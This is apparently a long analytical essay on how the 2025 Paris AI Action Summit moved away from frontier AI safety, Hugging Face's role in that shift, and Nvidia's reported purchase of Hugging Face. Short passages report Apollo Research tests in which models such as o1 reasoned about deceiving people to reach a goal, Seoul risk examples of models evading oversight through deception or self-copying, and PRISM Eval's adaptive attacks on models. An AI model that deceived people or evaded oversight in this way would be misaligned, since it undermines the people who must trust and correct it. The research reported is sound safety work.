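Nvidia was already a shareholder, as one of several investors in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023. Hajdari (2026), in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, mistakenly attributed the whole amount to Nvidia. Salesforce's investment arm led the round (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*).

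In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia to protect its independence. Delangue wouldn't confirm the offer (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). He said that "the planets aligned" in the summer of 2026 and that he had approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, himself. He thought open AI needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility".

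Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model developer and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, doubted that these promises would be enough. He told Forlini that new models generally have to work with Hugging Face's Transformers library, and that the library's owner would now have a reason to favour Nvidia over other chipmakers. He blamed "the dynamics of ownership" and didn't think a conspiracy would be needed. Nvidia could keep both of Huang's promises and still make its own chips the easiest to use.

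In 2025 Hugging Face told Washington that open models give companies "independence from single providers". Its agreement a year and a half later to join Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips, is awkward for that argument. Huang has campaigned for open models, but he also has a commercial reason to, because several big developers of closed models are designing their own chips. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia had warned that governments might restrict open-source AI or models from China.

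### The French reaction

French commentators disagreed about whether the country was losing a French company. Olivier (2026), in *Nvidia met la main sur Hugging Face*, called it "la pépite française", the French gem. LeMagIT's *Rachat d’Hugging Face* (2026) described it as Franco-American. Souveraine Tech's *Où sont les banques ?* treated it as a French company that had become American, and blamed a financial system that pushes founders to sell.

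Roland Lescure, the economy minister, also said that "our champions" would find money elsewhere if Europe did not have enough capital, and that the sale should be "a wake-up call". Macron had used the same phrase about European AI strategy in his summit speech nineteen months earlier. In June 2026 the government had announced €655 million for AI, according to Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026). Nvidia's purchase price was about 17 times that amount.

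France probably couldn't have blocked the sale. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* points out that the finance ministry can stop a foreign takeover of a strategic company only if the company is incorporated under French law. At best, the ministry could examine the Paris subsidiary. The post argues that the government would have had this power if Apple had tried to buy Mistral, as was rumoured in 2025.

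The sale did not turn the government against Nvidia either. Huang came to Paris on 13 October, announced investments in four start-ups and met Macron to discuss investment, open models and AI safety, according to FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026). Business France's summit brochure had listed two of the four, Doctolib and Pigment, among French successes. Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia’s help* (2026) put Nvidia's investment in Europe at almost $10 billion. Delangue had said he hoped the acquisition would bring more of Nvidia's money to France.

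Nvidia profits from governments' desire for AI sovereignty. FrenchWeb described how its chief executive, Jensen Huang, offers governments the means to build their own AI, which creates customers for his chips. South Korea's plan involved more than 260,000 chips. A country that buys its own Nvidia chips depends less on American cloud companies but still depends on an American supplier.

### What open models still offer France

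In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew access to its most powerful models after a White House order to keep them out of foreign hands, as AFP reported in *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*. Days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, found European leaders and technology executives preoccupied with sovereignty. The withdrawal is the best recent argument for open weights, because a French company running an open model on its own machines would not have lost it. People who work on frontier safety worry about open weights for the same reason, that they cannot be withdrawn once released.

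The sale of Hugging Face doesn't change any of this for models that people in France have already downloaded. Access to new models and updates is less secure, because most people get them through a single platform. Hugging Face was subject to American law long before Nvidia made its offer, and the US government could in principle have ordered it to restrict foreign users even then. France could reduce that risk without owning Hugging Face by keeping copies of the most important models in Europe.

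Chips are a harder problem, because open models can't make up for a shortage of hardware. The Jean Zay supercomputer has more than 1,400 Nvidia H100s, and Mistral's "sovereign" data-centre service was designed around 18,000 newer Nvidia chips. Business France described the market for AI chips as almost a monopoly and promised to support French research on chips and the software that runs them.

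## How far the summit moved away from frontier safety

Leaders in Paris spent much of their time on data centres and industrial policy, but the summit was big enough to have dealt with frontier safety as well. How far it moved away from frontier safety can be measured by the space the topic had on the agenda, the wording of the text governments signed, and the promises governments and companies made.

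| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the agenda | Main subject | One of three aims, with innovation and inclusivity | Part of one theme out of five |
| Wording on frontier safety | Warning of catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Examples of "severe risks", including help with biological weapons | Praise for the earlier summits, no mention of frontier AI |
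| New promises by governments | Joint research on frontier risks, an international scientific report | Proposals for shared risk thresholds, in time for Paris | None on frontier safety in the final text |
| New promises by companies | Testing before release, by four developers | Published safety frameworks, by sixteen companies | No new joint promise on frontier safety, but the Seoul frameworks were due |
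| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

The wording of the summit text changed most. Frontier AI was the main concern of the Bletchley text but is missing from the Paris one. The agenda changed less, since frontier safety was still part of one theme and the subject of many side events. Governments made no new promises on frontier safety in Paris, but several earlier promises fell due around the summit, and companies and scientists at least partly kept them.

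### A small share of a much bigger agenda

The change in focus was more gradual than *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests when it describes a move from "an exclusive focus on safety" to promoting the use of AI. In Seoul, governments had already put innovation and inclusivity next to safety in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). Energy wasn't an entirely new subject in Paris either, although the signatories there wrote that they were discussing it at a summit for the first time. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, had already offered to share examples of low-power chips that could limit AI's energy use, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

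Frontier safety had a smaller share of the agenda in Paris than at Bletchley, but more people may have discussed it, counting the side events. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at about 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS reported that some of the side events dealt with the new risks of frontier models, especially loss of human control.

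Frontier safety lost its place on the main stage. Leaders played it down in their speeches, and the companies that had promised safety frameworks used their time to show off new products. Yet at least one of those companies had said, in a press release from Seoul published by the UK government, that it looked forward to discussing its framework "alongside other companies" in France.

The leaders mostly talked about economic competition. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Macron said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" by simplifying its rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money for AI, on top of €150 billion that companies had pledged. The side events don't fully make up for this, because researchers can hold a conference on loss of control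 at any time, but rarely with several dozen heads of state and government in the same city.

### From catastrophic harm to "Trust and Safety"

The two summits' final declarations differ much more than their programmes do. The table compares *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) with the Paris declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

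| | Bletchley | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None named |
| Specific dangers | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation and others | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Safety work to come | "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | "continue the work on AI transparency" |
| Open models | No mention | "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" |
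| Uses of the word "frontier" | 8 | 0 |

Safety remained in the Paris text, although CSIS suggested it had vanished. Signatories wanted AI to be "safe", one of seven adjectives in a list that runs from "open" to "trustworthy". In a short paragraph on safety, they wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety, and used "note", a very weak verb in diplomatic texts, for the voluntary commitments made there.

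It's unclear whether the drafters meant "trust and safety" as online platforms use the term, but the only thing they called a risk was AI's effect on information integrity, which mostly means disinformation and fits the platforms' work well. Their paragraph doesn't mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, which the earlier summits had been about.

The Bletchley Declaration was broader than its reputation suggests. It also covered fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and the digital divide, and it never mentioned extinction. But unlike the Paris statement, it treated frontier AI as a separate problem, called understanding it "especially urgent", and gave the developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

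The summit texts moved toward openness as they moved away from frontier safety. Bletchley's signatories took no position on open models, while those in Paris named them as the focus of their "solutions". This was a political success for supporters of open models, but a fairly weak one, because the declaration doesn't define an open model. The term could mean downloadable weights or something much stricter, and the phrase about national frameworks leaves every government free to restrict such models.

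Twenty-three of the 29 participants listed in the Bletchley Declaration were also on the first list of Paris signatories. They had warned of catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier, and the models had since become far more capable.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

That first list had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency said more might sign in the following hours, according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Climate Action later counted 61 countries and the same two bodies, for a total of 63. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a figure of 64. China signed, as it had at Bletchley. It had attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement there.

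The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. CSIS reported that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The mild praise for AI safety was probably not the main obstacle.

A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told reporters that Britain would only sign initiatives that were in its national interest, a reason general enough to justify refusing any declaration. The government was more specific with the Financial Times, saying that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

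Not everyone believed this. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a commentary from Oxford's AI ethics institute, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain wanted to stay close to Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Starmer had promised in January to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". But the text didn't oblige anyone to regulate, so a dislike of regulation is a weak reason to reject it. A wish to please the new American administration is more plausible, though Britain may also have been sincere about security.

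Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration. Britain's official complaint, if sincere, was partly that the declaration neglected the kind of danger Britain had raised at Bletchley, but America's reported complaints had nothing to do with frontier safety.

### What governments promised

The Bletchley and Seoul summits set governments specific tasks. After Bletchley, British ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and do research, and that Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science.

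In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without proper safeguards. The ministers' two examples were a model giving meaningful help to a group trying to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Governments meant to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK government.

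The Paris declaration contains no risk thresholds and no date for agreeing on any. If officials discussed proposals in the nine months between the summits, the text their leaders signed doesn't include them. This was the most serious loss on frontier safety, because without agreed thresholds companies were left to decide for themselves how much risk was too much.

Governments still made specific promises on other subjects. They backed a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track its electricity use. Outside the declaration, more than 70 employers signed a pledge on AI at work that covered union consultation and training, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The declaration's signatories also listed four coming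 international events for following up on their commitments. None was devoted to safety, whereas the signatories at Bletchley had expected more "AI Safety Summits".

But the earlier promises shouldn't be idealised. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

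### The safety frameworks due in Paris

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) required the sixteen companies that signed it to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, which began on 10 February 2025.

Most of the original sixteen companies published a safety policy or a similar document. By March, METR had counted twelve frontier safety policies, ten from those companies and two from Nvidia and the start-up Magic. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents that METR did not count. It listed nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or the Chinese developer Zhipu. Mistral is the leading AI company in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

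The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded them nine days after the deadline, found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had left at least one component unfulfilled. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) used the same tracker and counted six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly, and six that had fallen short. The Midas Project considered the thresholds vague even at the companies that had complied fully.

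The policies also differed widely in substance. METR found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only seven included conditions for halting a model's development. Cohere, Hugging Face's partner on the AI Energy Score, wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Addressing those risks is useful, but they are not what the governments in Seoul had meant by severe risks.

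Still, this is the best evidence that companies had not abandoned their commitment to frontier safety. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three companies, which may have been the only ones that had them. The UK government added more organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to act, even though the host did not emphasise it.

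The later record is more worrying. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published a review of nine developers. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several reviewers share the institute's fears, so their grades are open to argument, but it is much easier to check whether a company has removed a promise from its policy.

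Mistral received a failing grade. It told Axios that the method penalised open models, since businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe carried risks too, which is close to Delangue's argument about concentrated power. But Meta also releases open models, and it published a framework in time for Paris. A company can release a model's weights and still explain which test results would make it keep the next model private.

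Some of the Seoul promise has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk levels, according to METR. The summits had little direct part in enforcing either.

### Vance, Amodei and the renamed institute

JD Vance, the US vice-president, made the clearest break with Bletchley. On 11 February he told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He added that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read*). He also attacked European rules on online content and data protection, and left before von der Leyen spoke.

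The speech is strong evidence about American policy but weaker evidence about the summit, because Vance's government had been in office for three weeks and the French had chosen their five themes long before. He mainly criticized regulation in general and European rules for online platforms, not tests for biological weapons. But a government that calls concern about safety hand-wringing is unlikely to agree to risk thresholds, and its agreement matters because most of the leading developers are American.

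Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the summit from the opposite side, calling it a "missed opportunity" in a statement that also thanked the French government. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own.

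Only part of Amodei's complaint was about frontier safety. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and to prepare for upheaval in the labour market. His company sells closed models, so he had commercial reasons to welcome some of this. The Future of Life Institute, which sells no models, was harsher and urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague.

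People who disliked the Bletchley agenda saw the same change. Tasioulas and colleagues called the Paris text "a welcome shift" from talk of AI safety and existential threats to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. They too thought the summit had missed an opportunity, in their view to get democracies to agree on how to regulate AI. The emphasis probably did move, since Amodei and his critics agree that it did, though they disagree about whether that was good.

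Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) quoted Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist, who took this as a sign that the shift had spread beyond Paris. The new name alone is poor evidence that the institute was abandoning frontier safety, since biological weapons and cyberattacks are security problems and Britain had just complained that the declaration neglected national security. Loss of control over AI fits the new name less well. The change shows at least that "safety" had become a less attractive word for a government to use in an institute's name.

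### The safety work that went on in Paris

The largest piece of work was the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review promised at Bletchley. Governments in Seoul had wanted the next edition in time for the French summit, and Bengio's team of about 100 experts published it shortly beforehand. According to Amodei, it covered the possibility that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control. Bengio then spent the week discussing these risks at side events. The leaders had the report but did not mention it in their declaration.

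France was also building some of the testing capacity that governments had called for at Bletchley, through its new evaluation institute, INESIA. China announced its own counterpart to the Western safety institutes, though CSIS cautioned that it worked somewhat differently. Both suggest that governments had not simply given up on safety. But such institutes can evaluate ordinary reliability as well as catastrophic risks, so their existence alone doesn't show how much frontier safety work they will do.

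The same caution applies to the week's safety conference, organised by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow who attended events that week, told Stanford HAI that safety discussions had engaged seriously with "present-day harms" and moved beyond hypothetical risks. She meant this as praise, but it is a mixed result for frontier safety, since people working on AI safety can still spend much of a conference on other dangers.

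Two of the 35 official "Convergence AI" challenges were more directly relevant. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive AI, ran six tests of whether leading models could reason about deceiving people to achieve a goal. According to the French government, some could, including OpenAI's o1, when the researchers gave them goals and put them in situations that encouraged deception. The tests didn't measure how often models deceive people in ordinary use, but they concerned loss of control, which the declaration no longer mentioned.

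PRISM Eval, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, ranked 25 language models by how well they resisted malicious instructions. It repeatedly adapted its attacks and scored each model partly on how long it withstood them. Such a ranking is relevant to frontier safety as well as to trust and safety, because the same weakness might let a user get abusive text from one model and help with a weapon from a more capable one.

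The French government listed PRISM Eval's ranking among the competition's ten major results. The list did not include Apollo's tests, which were the closest of the 35 projects to the original concerns of the Bletchley summit.

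## Whether Hugging Face and its allies contributed to the shift

Frontier safety lost its central place at the same summit where Hugging Face's causes did unusually well, so it is natural to suspect a connection. As an argument, the suspicion runs like this:

1. Advocates of open-source and sustainable AI won places in the summit's programme.
2. Those places came at the expense of frontier safety.
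3. Without these advocates, the summit would have kept more frontier safety.
4. Therefore they helped cause the move away from it.

The advocates certainly won places. Hugging Face led two of the 35 official challenges, helped found the Coalition for Sustainable AI, and backed Current AI and ROOST. The declaration also singled out open models. The other two premises are much harder to establish, because France may have wanted a different kind of summit even without their advocacy.

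The answer also depends on who counts as an ally. If everyone who promoted open AI in 2024 counts, the allies include the French government, which chose the agenda, so the claim is trivially true. It is worth testing only for people outside the government, such as the staff of Hugging Face and Mozilla. Martin Tisné is hard to classify because he was both a summit envoy and the founder of Current AI.

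### Opposing safety, redefining it or crowding it out

An organisation can make safety less prominent on an agenda by opposing it, for instance by lobbying against shared risk thresholds. It can also redefine safety so that a government can claim to have addressed it by funding content moderation. Or it can fill the agenda with other topics without ever mentioning safety.

Hugging Face's record before the summit contains little sign of outright opposition. Luccioni attacked the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, and Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, complained shortly before the summit that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns. But both were arguing about priorities, and neither is known to have asked France to drop tests for dangerous abilities. The company's campaign with Nvidia against "blanket restrictions" on open models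 began in 2026, too late to have affected the summit.

The case for redefinition is stronger. Jernite's argument for ROOST was about safety tools for platforms and developers, which fits the declaration's phrase "Trust and Safety". Hugging Face also signed the declaration. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists a few non-governmental signatories, and Hugging Face is the only individual company among them. Its signature shows that it was willing to accept a text that left out frontier AI, but not that anyone at the company helped write it.

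The company's record is best described as crowding out frontier safety. The energy rating and the low-energy contest took up some of the publicity the government had to give, though they were unrelated to frontier safety and Hugging Face didn't present them as a substitute for it. They could have changed the summit's direction only if France was still choosing the themes when Hugging Face applied.

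### France chose its themes before it asked for projects

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | France's AI commission, co-chaired by Anne Bouverot, sends its report to Macron |
| 21 May 2024 | Macron says Paris will become "the city of artificial intelligence" |
| June 2024 | A group preparing the public-interest AI theme starts work |
| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains why the summit no longer has "safety" in its name |
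| 18 September to 15 November 2024 | The public and experts send in ideas on the summit's key themes |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election |
| 25 November to 5 December 2024 | France accepts applications for the "Convergence AI" challenges |
| December 2024 | Mozilla and others hold a workshop on openness in Paris |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
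| 10 and 11 February 2025 | The summit takes place |

The French government's press release announcing the challenges, *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), lists all five themes as the summit's priorities. Hugging Face and the other applicants were therefore responding to an existing agenda.

The themes were probably several months older than that. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* dates the public-interest group to June and says all five preparatory groups met regularly from the summer. *AI and Democracy* describes an online consultation that began in September and asked for contributions on the summit's "key themes", so it too began after at least some of the themes had been chosen.

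Hugging Face could therefore have influenced the choice only in the first half of 2024. Luccioni's team was already working on the energy rating, and her co-author Anne-Laure Ligozat was helping to write the official definition of frugal AI. French officials could easily have picked up ideas from them. But energy did not become one of the five themes. The press kit covers it under innovation and culture and credits the work to consultations with more than 150 organisations in 20 countries.

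### The organisers' own reasons

Bouverot gave her reasons seven months before the summit, when she told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". She called public-interest AI the main thing she hoped to deliver. She also wanted a review of companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than new ones.

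She objected to frontier safety as a headline subject partly because she thought ordinary people wouldn't care about it. If a summit discussed frontier models and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), she asked, "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change, but she wanted work on testing to continue.

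Hugging Face came up twice in the interview, first as the creation of "a French guy", Delangue, and then as a platform where people publish test results. Bouverot didn't attribute any of her reasons for changing the summit to the company. She said the organisers were still consulting, so outsiders could have affected the details after July. By then, however, France had dropped "safety" from the name.

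She was franker about the economic motive when she appeared before the French parliament's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she described a clear economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. France was betting on open source and its own talent because the United States and China were ahead. She wanted a "third way" of smaller open-source models built for particular uses, which would also need less energy.

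Her plan sounds a lot like Hugging Face's, and she told the committee that the platform, "created by French entrepreneurs", strengthened the open-source approach. But she cited the company as an example to support a national policy, which is different from taking instructions from it. Hugging Face benefited from the policy whether or not it had lobbied for it.

Michel Guiniot, a far-right deputy, asked about a session on "efficient" AI governance and pointed out that Trump had recently created a department of efficiency. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the session titles well before the previous fortnight, and not for political reasons. She had an obvious reason to deny copying Trump, and her answer covered only the session titles. However, the November press release confirms that the organisers chose the five themes before he took office.

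The organisers' doubts about frontier safety went back further. In March 2024 the AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The commission suspected that talk of such dangers helped to justify rules that would protect the leading companies, most of them American, from competition. For example, it saw a US order that made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models as a way to slow down foreign developers and spy on them.

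The commission wanted policy to address other risks, including concentrated power, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures. France later put similar subjects on the summit's agenda. By 24 July 2024, Pouget had written that France had "deprioritized" the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley Park.

The commission's suspicion of the big AI companies resembles Luccioni's in 2023, and its worry about concentrated power resembles Delangue's. French officials may have got these ideas partly from Hugging Face, but they had plenty of other sources. France wanted to protect Mistral, whose co-founder sat on the commission, and *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how France pressed to loosen the EU's AI Act until the last minute. Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, according to Pouget, before Hugging Face became an important AI platform.

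Before Macron made her his envoy, Bouverot had also signed Mozilla's statement on openness, as had Jernite and Chaumond. This is good evidence that the organisers and the open-source movement agreed with each other, and it means that nobody needed to persuade her by the time she began planning the summit.

### The case for the open-source movement's influence

Rob Reich made the most direct claim that open-source advocates helped cause the shift. He told Stanford HAI that "three powerful tributaries" had turned AI governance away from safety: the open-source movement, DeepSeek, and France's ambition to do more than regulate American companies. In his view, the movement had steered discussion away from closed systems and toward "distributed innovation".

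Reich was at the summit and has no obvious stake in exaggerating the movement's importance. But he was giving his impression in an interview, and he didn't name Hugging Face, point to a decision that open-source campaigners had changed, or say how much each cause contributed. The causes also overlap, because France's ambition to build an industry around companies like Mistral gave the government its own reason to promote open source, whether or not anyone campaigned for it.

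Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* supports Reich's account on one point. In it, Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, wrote that open-source AI "was framed as a risk" at Bletchley Park. In Paris, she wrote, people increasingly recognised openness as essential to both safety and public-interest AI. She cited speeches by Ursula von der Leyen and by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who said open-source systems would improve trust and reduce bias. OpenUK (2025), a British open-technology group, repeated a story that speakers said "open source" only twice at Bletchley but constantly in Paris.

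Baker's contrast is probably a fair description of the mood at the two meetings, although the Bletchley Declaration took no position on open models. She was also describing the success of a cause Mozilla had campaigned for, and she counted Macron's €109 billion as evidence of momentum, though he announced it without mentioning open-source models. Even if she is right about everything, a summit could welcome open models more warmly without paying less attention to frontier safety, for example by also agreeing on tests for the most dangerous ones.

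The December workshop looks at first like evidence of a campaign, because two of the institutions behind it had close ties to Bouverot, the summit's organiser. Mozilla held it at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a leading French university, together with the university, Columbia's Institute of Global Politics and Fondation Abeona, which studies AI's effects on society. Bouverot chaired the board of the ENS and had co-founded Abeona, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*.

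The participants discussed how to persuade governments. According to Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance*, they worried that "open source" could sound ideological to policymakers, and many thought officials needed a clearer explanation of its value. Some suggested using "public interest AI" instead, because it was easier to connect with society's goals.

But they suggested it with the Paris summit's focus in mind, and public-interest AI had been one of the summit's official themes for months. The open-source advocates at the workshop were therefore adopting the government's vocabulary to win support for openness. Any influence they had was probably on how people understood the theme, since they recommended openness as a main way to achieve public-interest AI.

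Mozilla's list of fourteen workshop participants included officials from France's competition authority and its telecoms regulator, but nobody from Hugging Face. Camille François, who later launched ROOST, was there. Safety was also a central topic, but the main example came from trust and safety. Researchers and start-ups needed databases of known child sexual abuse images to clean their training data, and had trouble getting them. ROOST later worked on the same kind of problem, so the workshop fits the idea that the movement helped redefine safety better than the idea that it opposed safety.

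### Trump and DeepSeek came too late to set the agenda

The change of government in Washington can't explain the five themes or the summit's name. Bouverot said in July 2024 that she didn't know who would win the American election, and France had chosen the new name by then.

Trump's return could still have affected the declaration, which governments were negotiating around the time he took office. France might have removed strong language on safety in the hope of getting an American signature, but it would then be strange that the text kept the passages on inclusivity and the environment that the Americans reportedly disliked. Trump's return better explains the lack of progress on shared risk thresholds. The United States was unlikely to agree to any when Vance was about to tell the summit that he hadn't come to discuss safety.

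DeepSeek also released R1 three weeks before the summit, publishing the model's weights under a permissive licence. According to OpenUK, R1 reportedly cost about $5 million to train, against about $100 million for earlier models. Nvidia's share price fell by almost a fifth in a day. Ten days after the release, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

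French officials used this immediately. Bouverot told the parliamentary committee that DeepSeek proved open source could give newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete. But at the same hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France said the company had probably understated its costs. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, pointed out that R1 was not fully open because DeepSeek had not published all its data. Hugging Face had already begun building a fully open version of R1.

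So DeepSeek probably did more for the prestige of open models in the last weeks before the summit than anything Hugging Face did, but it strengthened a policy that France already had. Reich thought it also undermined one argument for that policy, that concern about safety was just a way of protecting the leading developers, because a newcomer could match them. That inference is hasty, because governments had not yet turned most of that concern into binding rules. DeepSeek's success shows that talk of safety hadn't kept competitors out, but strict licensing still might.

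### Whether the gains came at frontier safety's expense

Topics at a summit compete mainly for leaders' time and the host's publicity. Nothing suggests that the AI Energy Score in particular took the place of Apollo Research's tests for deception on the government's list of ten major challenge results. The list included the energy rating but not Apollo's tests, which looks a little like a swap, but it also included PRISM Eval's safety ranking and left out the Frugal AI Challenge.

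Crowding out by other topics is a poor explanation for the declaration, where frontier safety lost the most. A sentence on catastrophic misuse could have been added without deleting the one on energy. The Bletchley Declaration had covered frontier AI along with many other subjects.

The Paris preparations also dealt with frontier safety separately, so public-interest AI did not displace it at that stage. According to the press kit, the group on trust in AI had its own envoy, Guillaume Poupard, and brought together more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. Its planned results were to cover "serious risks that could result from malicious use" of AI. The declaration does not mention those risks, so either the group never proposed wording on them or somebody removed it during negotiations. Hugging Face is not known to have been involved in either case.

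The press kit doesn't mention loss of control. Bouverot said shortly before the summit that there was no evidence of this risk. An organiser who believes that has sufficient reason to leave it off the agenda, regardless of how many energy projects there are to include.

Hugging Face and its allies may have helped indirectly. In July 2024 Pouget warned that France's message still "needs some polishing" before it could compete with the British and American one. He argued that France had to offer something positive and convince other countries that it wasn't simply protecting its own AI companies. By February 2025 it had a $400 million fund for public-interest AI, a set of free safety tools, an energy rating and a coalition with dozens of members. Hugging Face, an American company with French founders and a good reputation among researchers, was involved in all four. These initiatives made it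 easier for France to present its turn away from frontier safety as a programme of its own.

I think this is the most plausible version of the claim that Hugging Face contributed.

 It concerns how well the new agenda went down with other countries, though, and not why France adopted it.

### How much power the advocates had

Several groups that wanted a summit about the public interest came away feeling powerless. The AI Now Institute, whose two directors attended as delegates, supported France's attempt to build an open, decentralised alternative to the big AI companies. But it complained that the terms of the global AI race "are being set outside the Summit", in private conversations between companies and the governments courting them. It also said that people at the summit too often discussed AI as a tool for sustainability instead of facing the strain AI puts on the environment.

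Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing creative work, gave a similar account in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact*. It had a place on a panel but acknowledged that groups like it "may not hold the pen on drafting declarations". It heard "open source" and "public interest" in many of the major speeches, but found the political statements about the public interest vague. Many of the people interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* noticed that leaders praised open and sustainable AI, then attacked regulation and committed hundreds of billions to AI without clear safeguards.

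Campaigners have some reason to play down their influence, because doing so helps them argue for a bigger role next time. Their complaints also concern the summit itself more than the months of preparation, when some of their allies had formal positions. Baker and a representative of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, sat on the steering committee. The committee met five times and gave general guidance to the five preparatory groups. Hugging Face isn't known to have had a seat on it.

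Even so, the committee member from Partnership on AI attributed the decision to the hosts, writing that the French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits. Safety campaigners could reach the organisers too. On 26 November, the Future of Life Institute (2024) addressed recommendations to Macron and Bouverot, thanking them for emphasising action. The themes were already set by then, so these recommendations, like Hugging Face's applications, came too late to change them.

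### Seoul and New Delhi as comparisons

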